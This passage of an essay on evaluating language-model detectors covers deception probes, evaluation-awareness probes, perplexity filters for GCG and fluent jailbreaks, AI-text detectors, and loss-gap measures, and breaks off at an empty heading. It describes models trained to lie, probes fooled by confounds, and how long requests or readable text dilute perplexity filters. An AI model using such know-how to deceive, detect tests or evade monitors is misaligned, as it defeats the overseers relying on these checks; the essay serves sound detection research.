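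Cooney and colleagues tested two probes and a classifier of word probabilities. On prompted lies, the methods' median balanced accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.85, but on trained lies it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The highest score in that second range came from their new Did-You-Lie probe, which adds the question "Did you lie?" after the answer and reads the activations at the model's reply. A language model that read the written reasoning did best on the trained lies, with 0.82. Cooney and colleagues point out that this text-only method had an unfair advantage, because they had selected models whose reasoning stated the hidden belief.

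It is also hard to verify what a model believes. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to deceive, and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. If a model has only learned to repeat a false sentence, a lie detector may be right not to flag it. Cooney and colleagues also re-examined a well-known deception probe, whose developers had reported a true positive rate of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. After they corrected a discrepancy in how the published code set the threshold, the true positive rate was 73.2%.

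### An AUROC below 0.5

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for the clues that such probes use. They told models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and collected the characters' false answers. The same models gave true answers as ordinary assistants. In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. In the second, the researchers placed both the true and the false answers after the character's prompt, which removed that clue.

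Another test used prompts where the true answer broke an instruction and the false answer followed it. For example, a prompt might ask for 7 + 6 and tell the model to answer in square brackets, with "(13)" as the true answer and "[11]" as the false one. The table gives AUROCs for four of the probes on Llama-3.3-70B.

| Probe | How training contrasted true and false | Each answer after its own prompt | Both after the character's prompt | Truth against obedience |
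|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE | true facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| Did-You-Lie | prompts to be honest or deceptive | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| DolusChat | true and false answers to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new probe | true and false statements, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

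On another model, Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe had an AUROC of only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's prompt. A random true answer got a more honest score than a random false answer only 17.1% of the time. Chance is 50%, so the probe separated true from false answers fairly well, but in the wrong direction. Reversing its scores would give an AUROC of 0.829, but a developer couldn't simply do that, because a detector that scores 0.901 in another setting would then score 0.099 there.

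A score below 0.5 can arise when a probe relies on a cue that usually accompanies the truth and the test reverses that relation. Suppose the truth moves a probe's scores by one standard deviation and obedience moves them by two. If true answers are also the obedient ones, the means are three standard deviations apart, and the formula Φ(d/√2) gives an AUROC of 0.98. If obedience is the same for both kinds of answer, the AUROC is 0.76. If only the false answers are obedient, d is −1 and the AUROC is 0.24. The probe is the same in all three cases, and it responds to the truth in all of them, but obedience counts for more. (With only a few test items, a score somewhat below 0.5 can also be bad luck.)

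The DolusChat probe's score barely fell in the second test, presumably because it was trained on true and false answers to the same prompt. It still scored only 0.032 when truth conflicted with obedience, so removing one clue from the training data left another. The new probe scored perfectly on that test, but von Klinski and colleagues designed its training data to separate truth from obedience. Its 0.976 on the characters' answers is better evidence, although different characters wrote the true and false answers, so the two may differ in style.

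The cause of the 0.171 result remains unclear. On Gemma 4, the Did-You-Lie probe was nearly perfect on three tests that set the truth against obedience, the likelihood of the answer, and the character's private belief. The researchers conclude that other clues probably remain. It's also debatable whether the probe was wrong, since a model playing a flat-earther contradicts the character's beliefs when it says the Earth is round. Von Klinski and colleagues define a lie by what the ordinary assistant believes, because a false answer can harm a user whichever character the model is playing.

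### Telling the explanations apart

The table shows what to expect from a probe that detects the intended property and from one that detects only a cue, such as format.

| Control | A probe that reads the property | A probe that reads only the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs that differ only in the property | separates them | scores about 0.5 |
| Crossed design | changes its answer with the property, in either format | changes its answer with the format |
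| Harmless rewrite that keeps the cue | doesn't flag it | flags it |
| Harmful rewrite without the cue | flags it | doesn't flag it |
| Test set where the cue points the wrong way | stays above 0.5 | falls below 0.5 |
| New dataset without the cue | still works | scores about 0.5 |

Matched pairs can also be used to train probes. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built probes from 16 pairs of prompts. One prompt in each pair told the model it was talking to a real user, and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other, averaged the 16 differences, and used the result as the probe's weights. Because the weights came only from these pairs, they could not encode what benchmarks usually look like.

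Heidari and colleagues tested whether the probes could tell real chats from questions in an honesty benchmark, but the two sets of text were not matched. In each of six models, the AUROC was above 0.7 at the best layer, but at some layers it was below 0.5. Choosing the best of dozens of layers by their test scores makes a probe look better than it is. The researchers also compared the probes with random weights and concluded that the separation was specific to evaluation awareness. That comparison doesn't rule out the possibility that the probes respond to the benchmark's format. A word-count classifier could probably tell the two sources apart too, so an AUROC of 0.7 is hard to interpret without that baseline.

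They also changed the activations, which tests cause and effect more directly. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluator" side during generation made the models more likely to mention being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. So the weights capture something that influences what a model says about tests. But on individual prompts, the probe's score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

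Detectors that read only text need these controls too. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), language models judge whether a transcript comes from a test. The researchers had six models judge real-use transcripts from all six, with about 50 transcripts for each pairing of judge and writer. Since all the transcripts came from real use, which model wrote them ideally shouldn't affect the scores, but it accounted for 11.25% of the variation. All six judges rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the least test-like.

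Li and colleagues tried to remove this effect by having the judge's own model rewrite up to the last nine messages of each conversation, but the model that originally wrote the conversation still explained between 8.4% and 11.3% of the variation. They recommend using transcripts of real use from the same model family as the judge. The tasks could also differ between the original models, because users chose a model for each task, but a further analysis attributed most of the effect to writing style.

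When a probe scores lower on a new dataset, the drop can have several causes, and running the text-only baseline on the same data helps to distinguish them. Baez and colleagues tested their factual sycophancy probes on opinions. On Gemma, the AUROC fell only from 0.98 on factual claims to 0.91 on opinions, while on Llama it fell from 0.91 to 0.61. They conclude that Llama represents the two kinds of sycophancy more differently than Gemma does. Another possible explanation is that Llama uses different words when it gives in about a fact and when it gives in about an opinion. Training a word-count classifier on the factual answers and testing it on the opinions would have helped to check this, but they report its scores only for training and testing on the same kind of sycophancy.

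## Perplexity as a detector of suspicious text

A perplexity detector needs only a language model, known as the reference model, and a threshold, whereas probes and word-count classifiers need labelled examples. It flags a text if the text's perplexity under the reference model is above the threshold. Developers have used this method to look for jailbreak prompts that contain gibberish. To look for AI-written text, they flag low perplexity instead, because such text tends to be predictable. Some membership inference attacks also flag low perplexity.

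Log loss and perplexity always rise together, so a threshold on one flags the same texts as the equivalent threshold on the other. Log loss is easier to work with because its values roughly follow a normal distribution, as Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026) found in *Different Time, Different Language*, a study of AI-text detectors in Czech.

### The gap and the spread

Suppose an evaluator scores 2,000 ordinary prompts and 2,000 attack prompts. The mean log losses are 3.00 and 3.10 nats, equivalent to perplexities of 20.1 and 22.2, and both sets have a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the difference is

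0.5 × √(1/2,000 + 1/2,000) = 0.0158

so the gap of 0.10 is 6.3 standard errors. If the two kinds of prompt really had the same mean, a gap this large would turn up by chance less than once in a billion tries.

A detector judges one prompt at a time, so its accuracy depends on the size of the gap relative to the spread of scores across individual prompts. That ratio, d, is 0.10/0.5 = 0.2 here. If the scores are normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(0.2/√2), or about 0.56, and the TPR at an FPR of 1% is about 1.7%. A filter that flags 20 of the 2,000 ordinary prompts would therefore catch about 34 of the 2,000 attacks.

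Collecting more prompts makes the estimate of the gap more precise but doesn't improve the detector. With n prompts on each side, the gap is d√(n/2) standard errors, where d is the gap in standard deviations. The AUROC doesn't depend on n. With d = 0.2 and 200,000 prompts on each side, the gap would be 63 standard errors and the AUROC would still be 0.56.

The table shows how large the gap must be for the detector to be useful, with the same standard deviation of 0.5 and 2,000 prompts on each side.

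| Gap in log loss | Perplexities | Standard errors | AUROC | TPR at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 20 and 22 | 6 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
| 0.50 | 20 and 33 | 32 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 1.00 | 20 and 55 | 63 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 1.80 | 20 and 122 | 114 | 0.99 | 90% |

Real data can closely resemble the upper rows. Al Ali and colleagues compared 450 essays by learners of Czech with 450 by native schoolchildren. Mean log loss was 3.48 for the learners (standard deviation 0.57) and 3.19 for the schoolchildren (standard deviation 0.49). The difference is about eight standard errors, but these figures imply an AUROC of only about 0.65 for telling the two groups apart.

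### Filters for gibberish suffixes

In 2023, researchers published a jailbreak method called Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). It appends a string of tokens to a harmful request and keeps changing the string until the model is likely to comply. The resulting suffix usually looks like gibberish, so a perplexity filter was an obvious defence.

In *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, Alon and Kamfonas (2023) used GPT-2 to measure the perplexity of 1,407 attack prompts that they had made with the GCG code. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. They also measured about 175,000 ordinary prompts from several public collections, some of which had perplexities ten times as high as the attacks. The ordinary prompts with high perplexity were often single words or short phrases, especially ones with foreign words, code, formulas or spelling mistakes.

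The best single perplexity threshold was about 1,000, which gave an F2 of 87.2%. F2, calculated as 5TP/(5TP + 4FN + FP), is a variant of F1 that gives more weight to recall. A detector that flagged every prompt would have had an F2 of only about 7%, because attacks made up about 1.4% of the test prompts.

Alon and Kamfonas then trained a classifier on two features, perplexity and the number of tokens, and F2 rose to 94.2%. Their counts imply about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 ordinary test prompts. Length helped because a GCG prompt consists of a whole request plus a long suffix, while many of the ordinary prompts with extreme perplexity were very short.

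That result is hard to generalise. Suffix length depends partly on a setting in the attack program, which another attacker could change. The attacks also came from only 67 requests, with about 20 suffixes each, so the training and test sets probably shared many requests. The classifier caught 355 of the 359 machine-made attacks in the test set but none of the 23 human-written jailbreaks, whose perplexities were similar to those of ordinary text.

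In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) instead set the threshold at the highest perplexity among AdvBench's harmful requests, scored without any suffix. The filter then caught at least 99% of GCG attacks on each of five models and, by construction, flagged none of the plain AdvBench requests. But it flagged an average of 6.3% of the ordinary instructions in AlpacaEval. AdvBench's requests are short, similar commands, so their highest perplexity is a poor threshold for ordinary users' prompts.

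Jain and colleagues say that rejecting one in ten ordinary queries would be untenable, and suggest sending flagged prompts to other defences instead. With a false positive rate of 6.3% and one attack per 1,000 prompts, at most about 1.6% of flagged prompts would be attacks.

### Averages, windows and single tokens

Perplexity is based on an average over tokens, so an ordinary passage can dilute a strange one. If a request has n_r tokens with a mean log loss of L_r, and a suffix has n_s tokens with a mean of L_s, the log loss of the whole prompt is

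L = (n_r L_r + n_s L_s) / (n_r + n_s)

Suppose the log loss is 3.5 nats per token for the request (a perplexity of 33) and 9 for a 20-token suffix (about 8,100).

| Length of the request | Perplexity of the whole prompt | Highest perplexity in any 10-token window |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 1,296 | 8,100 |
| 20 tokens | 518 | 8,100 |
| 100 tokens | 83 | 8,100 |
| 500 tokens | 41 | 8,100 |
| 1,000 tokens | 37 | 8,100 |

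A perplexity threshold of 1,000 catches the suffix only when it follows the shortest request. After 1,000 ordinary tokens, the suffix raises perplexity from 33 to 37, far less than the usual differences between prompts.

Lack of context raises the perplexity of short prompts, and their average loss per token is also less stable. If the losses of single tokens had a standard deviation of 3 nats and were independent, the mean over 9 tokens would have a standard deviation of 1 nat, compared with 0.1 over 900 tokens. Alon and Kamfonas got no perplexity value for prompts such as "Yes" and "thanks", because GPT-2 had no next token to predict.

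A windowed filter avoids the dilution by splitting the prompt into short chunks and flagging it if any chunk has a high perplexity. However, longer prompts are more likely to cause false alarms because they have more chunks. If each ordinary chunk has a 1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance of a false alarm is 9.6% for a prompt of 10 chunks and 63% for one of 100. Jain and colleagues' windowed filter, with chunks of 10 tokens, flagged 8.9% of the AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 6.3% for the plain filter. On one model it flagged 16%.

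Another approach is to label individual tokens. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method that favours giving neighbouring tokens the same label, so one surprising token, such as an unusual name, is less likely to cause an alarm than a run of them. The labels also show which part of the prompt looks suspicious.

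Perplexity doesn't help detect an attack that contains no surprising tokens. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) measured the perplexity of 21 texts before and after an attack called BEAST. The attack raised the average perplexity of nine texts and the maximum perplexity of only two. Both measures varied so much between texts that any threshold would have produced many errors.

### Fluent attacks and matched prompts

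Attackers can write readable jailbreaks by hand or use programs that favour fluent text, and either method removes most of the perplexity gap. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a perplexity filter for emails that Google's Gemini models retrieve. The filter worked extremely well against an attack that produces unreadable text and poorly against one that produces readable text. The evaluation gives only the share of attacks detected, so it doesn't show how many harmless emails the filter would flag.

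In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, a perplexity filter flagged none of 3,000 records, including 346 successful jailbreaks, at any of five thresholds. All five thresholds were too high to flag anything, so the results don't support the audit's conclusion that the filter provides no information about such attacks "at any threshold". An AUROC would have shown whether the jailbreaks tended to have higher perplexities than the other records.

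In *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026) built a test set in which whole-prompt perplexity couldn't help. They collected 1,012 attack prompts made with five methods, three of which produce fluent text. They sorted the perplexities of the fluent attacks into 70 bins on a logarithmic scale and chose 1,012 harmless prompts with the same distribution. They repeated the matching for each of six models.

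As intended, whole-prompt perplexity had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51. Its F1 was 0.67 on every model, no better than flagging everything.

Matching is a good test of whether a new detector adds anything to perplexity, but it doesn't show how a perplexity filter would perform on real traffic, where nobody has chosen the harmless prompts to resemble attacks. It also doesn't show that perplexity fails against every kind of attack. The researchers left GCG and one other method out of the matching, so GCG's suffixes may still have high perplexities that are offset in the overall AUROC by lower values elsewhere.

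Windowed perplexity did much better on the same prompts, with an AUROC between 0.77 and 0.91 for the best window size on each model. The best size ranged from 1 to 15 tokens, so a developer can't assume the best size for one model will be best for another.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues' own detector keeps a running total. At each position it measures entropy, which is how uncertain the model is about the next token before seeing it. It subtracts the median entropy of the developer's fixed instructions to the model and divides by a measure of their spread, giving a standardised value Z_t. It then updates the total:

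W_t = max(0, W_(t−1) + Z_t − k)

The detector flags the prompt if W reaches a threshold. In the main experiments, k is 0. A value of 3 followed by three values of −1 raises W to 3 and then returns it to 0, while five consecutive values of 1 raise it to 5. With a threshold of 4, the detector flags only the second sequence, although the first contains the highest single value.

On LLaMA-2-7B, this detector had an AUROC of 0.88 and an F1 of 0.82, compared with 0.77 and 0.74 for the best windowed filter. Its F1 was higher on all six models, though by only 0.001 on one of them. The running total seems to matter more than the choice of entropy, because with a running total of ordinary token losses instead, the AUROC on LLaMA-2-7B rose to 0.92. So the losses used to compute perplexity did contain useful information about these attacks, but averaging them over the whole prompt had hidden it.

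Some of that information may be prompt length. A running total has more chances to grow in a longer prompt, and the researchers matched the prompts on perplexity but not on length. The highest F1 on every model came from setting k = −0.5, which adds 0.5 to the total at every token even when the entropy is exactly normal. A baseline that only counts tokens would show how much of the result comes from length.

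The new detector's lead also disappeared when the researchers set the threshold without one kind of attack and then tested on that kind. With k = 0, its average F1 was between 0.45 and 0.49, slightly below the best windowed filter's 0.47 to 0.51. These values aren't comparable with the earlier 0.82, because each test had only 100 to 312 attacks against 1,012 harmless prompts. Both detectors still did better than flagging every prompt, which would score about 0.28 on average across the five kinds.

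False alarms are a bigger problem in actual use. At the threshold with the best F1 on LLaMA-2-7B, 20% of the flagged prompts were harmless. With an F1 of 0.82, this implies a TPR of about 85% and an FPR of about 22%. At those rates, if one prompt in 1,000 were an attack, about 0.4% of flagged prompts would be attacks. The researchers also tested the detector as a first filter for LLaMA Guard, a language model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. In a stream with 4.2% attacks, the filter cut the share of prompts that LLaMA Guard had to check to 58% without lowering F1.

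### AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text often look for low perplexity, and the gap between human and AI text can be large when the texts are all of one kind. Al Ali and colleagues used the small model Llama 3.2 1B to score articles and books from a Czech corpus and imitations by GPT-4o. The mean log loss was 3.30 for the human texts (standard deviation 0.27) and 2.14 for the imitations (standard deviation 0.29). A threshold of 2.72, halfway between the means, would catch about 98% of the imitations and wrongly flag about 2% of the human texts.

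The same threshold would be useless for some other kinds of writing. The table gives the false-positive rates calculated from the study's means and standard deviations, assuming log losses are normally distributed.

| Human-written Czech texts | Mean log loss | Standard deviation | Share below 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus of news, non-fiction and fiction | 3.30 | 0.27 | 2% |
| Essays by learners | 3.48 | 0.57 | 9% |
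| Essays by native schoolchildren | 3.19 | 0.49 | 17% |
| Online news | 2.82 | 0.36 | 39% |
| Thesis abstracts from 2020–2021 | 2.34 | 0.36 | 85% |
| Wikipedia articles | 2.40 | 0.30 | 86% |

Students wrote those abstracts before ChatGPT existed, so the abstracts' low log loss presumably comes from the conventions of academic writing. Wikipedia's log loss may be low because the reference model trained on it.

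### Second-language writers

The best-known complaint about these detectors is that they wrongly flag text by people writing in a second language. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 essays written by Chinese students for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. Al Ali and colleagues give the average false-positive rates as 61.3% for the TOEFL essays and 5.1% for the eighth-graders' essays. About a fifth of the TOEFL essays were flagged by all seven detectors, and those essays had especially low perplexities.

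The two groups of essays differ in topic and writers' ages as well as in the writers' first language. An experiment described in *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) gives better evidence that wording matters. When ChatGPT made the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays sound more native, the detectors flagged fewer of them, even though an AI system had now edited them. When ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, their perplexity fell and the detectors flagged more.

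Al Ali and colleagues later ran a commercial detector, Plagramme, on both sets. It flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the American ones. They call this notable progress since 2023, which is plausible. But they chose Plagramme because it performed well, so it is fairer to compare it with the best of the seven older detectors, which flagged 48%, than with their average. Within the TOEFL essays, Plagramme's scores had almost no correlation with log loss, so low perplexity doesn't seem to explain its remaining errors.

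In Czech, the researchers found no consistent bias. Plagramme flagged 2 of 100 learners' essays and 1 of 100 native schoolchildren's. The learners' essays had higher log loss than the schoolchildren's, probably because of grammatical mistakes. A limited vocabulary makes text more predictable, but in Czech, which has many word endings to get wrong, mistakes seem to have a larger effect in the opposite direction. A developer therefore can't assume that a bias measured in English will appear in another language.

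Length may matter too. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported a significant gap between native and non-native writers only for texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but any average over a short text is based on fewer words.

In the largest recent test, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on 135,389 documents by non-native writers of English, before and after professional editing. One of the researchers works for the editing company. On the documents from 2018 to 2022, nearly all older than ChatGPT, the false-positive rates ranged from 0.0% to 100.0%.

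Those extremes are due more to the thresholds than to the writers. The detector based on average log-likelihood flagged 99.8% of the unedited documents, but Park and colleagues had set it to flag any text with a log loss below 5 nats, or a perplexity below about 148. Most competent English prose is well below that, as the human narratives in *Voice Under Revision* were, so at this setting the detector flags almost everything, whoever wrote it.

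Binoculars, the detector with a rate of 0.0%, also has a reported F1 of 1.000. The test contained no AI-written text, so the researchers must have treated "human" as the positive class. A detector that never flags anything would get the same score, so the test can't show whether Binoculars would catch any AI-written text.

Comparing each document before and after editing is more informative, because its author and content stay the same. Editing raised the false-positive rate of Fast-DetectGPT, which uses language-model probabilities, from about 25% to 30–32%. It lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, from 17–22% to 8–9%. These figures are ranges because two of the published tables disagree. Park and colleagues say that the choice of threshold doesn't affect these changes, but that can't be right, because a detector that already flags 99.8% of documents has almost no room to flag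 more. Still, the opposite changes show that human editing alone can change a detector's verdict, and that the direction depends on the detector.

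## How large a small perplexity gap between two models is

In the invented report, perplexity on one text rises by 0.2 after a change to the model. The developer can't tell whether that is large or small without comparing it with something. Converting it to log loss helps, because a difference in log loss corresponds to a ratio of perplexities. A rise of 0.2 in perplexity is a rise of 0.065 nats per token if perplexity started at 3, 0.020 if it started at 10, and 0.007 if it started at 30. In the middle case, perplexity goes from 10.0 to 10.2 and log loss from 2.3026 to 2.3224.

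### Compared with measurement noise

Some documents are much harder to predict than others, so the average loss depends on which documents happen to be in the test text. In this invented example, models A and B each predict the same six equally long documents.

| Document | Log loss, A | Log loss, B | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.90 | 1.91 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 2.10 | 2.13 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 2.25 | 2.27 | 0.02 |
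| 4 | 2.35 | 2.37 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.53 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 2.72 | 2.73 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 2.303 | 2.323 | 0.020 |
| Standard error | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.003 |

The gap of 0.02 is six standard errors, since the differences in the last column have a standard error of 0.0033. Subtracting one model's loss from the other's on each document removes the difficulty they share, as on document 6, which is hard for both. Combining the standard errors of the two averages would give √(0.108² + 0.108²) = 0.153, and the gap would look like it could easily be noise.

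*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in uncertainty and gives a formula that also handles related items. Applied to perplexity, it starts from the difference d between the two models' losses on each of n tokens:

SE = (1/n) √( Σ_documents ( Σ_tokens (d − d̄) )² )

The inner sum runs over the tokens of one document, and d̄ is the mean difference over all tokens. (With as few as six documents the formula gives an error that is somewhat too small.)

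Grouping by document is necessary because tokens in the same document aren't independent. A model that has become worse at French will do worse throughout a French document. With 100 documents of m = 1,000 tokens each, and a standard deviation of 0.3 nats for d, treating the 100,000 tokens as independent gives a standard error of 0.00095. If differences within a document have a correlation ρ of only 0.01, the correction 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which also applied to similar red-team prompts, multiplies the variance by about 11. The standard error therefore grows by a factor of √11, to 0.0031.

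Real models show how much pairing can help. llama.cpp's *Perplexity*, a documentation page for a program that runs language models on ordinary computers, measures the damage from quantization, which means storing a model's weights with fewer bits. One setting shrinks Llama 3 8B from 15.0 to 6.1 GiB and raises its perplexity from 6.232 to 6.253. Each of those figures has a standard error of 0.038, so separate averages would give the rise of 0.022 an error of 0.054. The paired error is 0.0019. The general formula for two correlated measurements explains the difference:

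SE(B − A) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ SE_A SE_B)

Here ρ is 0.9988, so almost everything under the square root cancels, and the rise is nearly 12 standard errors. The documentation doesn't mention grouping by document, so the true standard error may be larger, but even if it were three times as large, the rise would still be about four standard errors.

Pairing helps less when the models differ more. At a much harsher setting, the correlation is 0.896 and pairing only cuts the error from 0.074 to 0.034. Pairing also tends to help less on tests with right-or-wrong answers. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one answer per problem, the difference between two models has to be about 11 percentage points to be significant without pairing, and about 8 points with it.

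A perplexity gap can be many standard errors wide and still be trivial. In a llama.cpp comparison of two 16-bit number formats for the same Llama model, perplexity differed by 0.0025 ± 0.0005. That is almost five standard errors but only 0.0004 nats, and I doubt anyone would hesitate to switch formats because of it.

### Compared with training compute

Developers spend a great deal of computing power to lower a model's loss, so another way to judge a gap is to ask how much training it would undo. A scaling law, which is a curve that researchers fit to the losses of many trained models, gives the exchange rate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, fitted this one for compute C:

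L = (C_c / C)^0.050

The constant C_c, about 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop/s-days, cancels when we compare two losses. The model with a perplexity of 10.0 corresponds to (2.3224/2.3026)^(1/0.050) = 1.19 times as much compute as the model with a perplexity of 10.2, so the rise from 10.0 to 10.2 is equivalent to training with 84% of the compute.

Under this law the loss would fall towards zero with unlimited compute, which can't be right, because nobody can predict every word of a text. Kaplan and colleagues say themselves that the curve must flatten eventually. Many later laws therefore include an irreducible loss E, a floor that no amount of training gets below. The best known comes from a DeepMind team led by Hoffmann, who trained over 400 models in 2022 for a project called Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from a published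 plot and refitted the law:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Compute is roughly 6ND. If a developer always splits it between N and D in the best way, the part of the loss above the floor shrinks as C^(−γ), where γ = αβ/(α + β) and α and β are the two exponents. That gives γ = 0.178, and the compute factor for a gap is

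((L_B − E) / (L_A − E))^(1/γ) = (0.5052/0.4854)^5.61 = 1.25

The gap is equivalent to 25% more compute with a floor and 19% more without one. These estimates are close because a law fitted without a floor has a smaller exponent, which offsets the missing floor. If we deleted the floor from the refitted law and kept its exponent, the compute factor would be only 1.05. The estimates diverge as the loss gets closer to the floor. *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) gives another fit to the Chinchilla runs, with a floor of 1.76 and the exponent fixed at 1/6. The table shows the compute factor for a rise of 0.02 nats from three starting losses.

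| Scaling law | Floor E | Exponent | From 2.30 | From 2.00 | From 1.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | none | 0.050 | 1.19 | 1.22 | 1.23 |
| Hoffmann's team, original fit | 1.6934 | 0.155 | 1.23 | 1.50 | 1.82 |
| *Neural Scaling Universality* | 1.76 | 0.167 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 2.23 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.8172 | 0.178 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 3.37 |

The last three rows describe the same set of training runs, yet at a loss of 1.90 they give values from 1.8 to 3.4. The refit is more believable than the original, whose fitting program stopped too early, as one of the lead researchers later confirmed. But the refit's estimate of the floor has a standard error of 0.03. Moving the floor by that much, with the exponent unchanged, changes the 3.37 to between 2.5 and 6.1, while the 1.25 stays between 1.24 and 1.27. The last column is also outside the range of the data, because the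 loss scale on the plot that Besiroglu and colleagues worked from runs from 2.00 to 5.00.

To convert a perplexity gap into a compute equivalent, a developer needs a scaling law fitted to similar models on the same test text. Llama 3 8B's perplexity of 6.232, for example, is a loss of 1.83, just above the refitted floor of 1.8172. Putting that loss into the refitted formula would make even the tiniest gap look like an enormous reduction in compute, but the result would not be valid because the floor was estimated on different text with a different tokenizer.

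### Compared with a broken model

Researchers who study the inside of language models often express a loss gap as a percentage. They use sparse autoencoders, tools that re-express a model's activations as a combination of a few interpretable features out of a large stock. To check how much gets lost, they replace one layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and let the model continue from there. The usual score, "loss recovered", is

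(L_zero − L_recon) / (L_zero − L_clean)

L_clean is the loss of the untouched model, L_recon is the loss with the reconstruction, and L_zero is the loss after setting the activations to zero. A perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and one whose loss equals L_zero scores 0%.

The problem is that the denominator is large. Suppose the unmodified model has a loss of 2.303 nats, and zeroing raises it to log 100,000 = 11.513, the loss of an untrained model that spreads its probability evenly over 100,000 tokens. The denominator is then 11.513 − 2.303 = 9.21 nats. The last column below uses the refitted law from *Chinchilla Scaling*.

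| Added loss (nats) | Perplexity | Loss recovered | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 10.2 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 0.10 | 11.1 | 98.9% | 35% |
| 0.25 | 12.8 | 97.3% | 10% |
| 0.50 | 16.5 | 94.6% | 2% |
| 1.00 | 27.2 | 89.1% | 0.2% |

A score that looks excellent can correspond to the loss of a model trained with far less compute. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, but when its reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute. They reported the 98.2% in a footnote "for completeness" and recommended the compute figure instead.

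They object to zeroing because even a very poor reconstruction scores highly against it. The activations were the residual stream, which carries everything the model has computed about each token up to that layer, so zeroing them leaves the later layers with nothing to work from. A reconstruction that kept only crude information, such as which words are common, would recover a good part of the loss.

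*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary sparse autoencoder with one whose feature directions started at random values and were kept close to them throughout training. The constrained autoencoder explained 79% of the variance in the activations, against 85% for the ordinary one. It could still adjust its directions a little, so 79% isn't quite the score of an autoencoder that has learned nothing. Explained variance is also a different measure from loss. Still, the result suggests that most of the 85% doesn't require carefully learned features.

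Researchers still use loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026) and Mendoza-Smith's *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) both give the formula with zeroed activations, and *C²R* (2026) includes the score among its main metrics. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has a table for the model Qwen3-8B with values between 0.92 and 0.97. In one pair of rows, using 100 times as much data raises the score only from 0.948 to 0.958. If zeroing the activations raises the loss by 9.2 nats, that 0.01 increase in the score equals about 0.09 nats, more than four times the loss gap between perplexities of 10.0 and 10.2.

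Mendoza-Smith reports a score that is further removed from the raw loss because it compares two autoencoders. A compressed autoencoder for Qwen2.5-3B keeps 84% of the loss recovered by a full-sized one. Even if the full-sized one recovered all of the loss, the missing 16% would be about 1.5 nats, given the same assumed increase in loss from zeroing the activations. That is enough to more than quadruple perplexity.

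In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) instead report the increase in loss itself, which they call the splice cost. They also found that explained variance can mislead in much the same way. In Qwen-2.5-7B, a single direction accounts for about 99.9% of the variance in the activations and is easy to reconstruct. Their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance in the other directions.

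### How far to trust a compute equivalent

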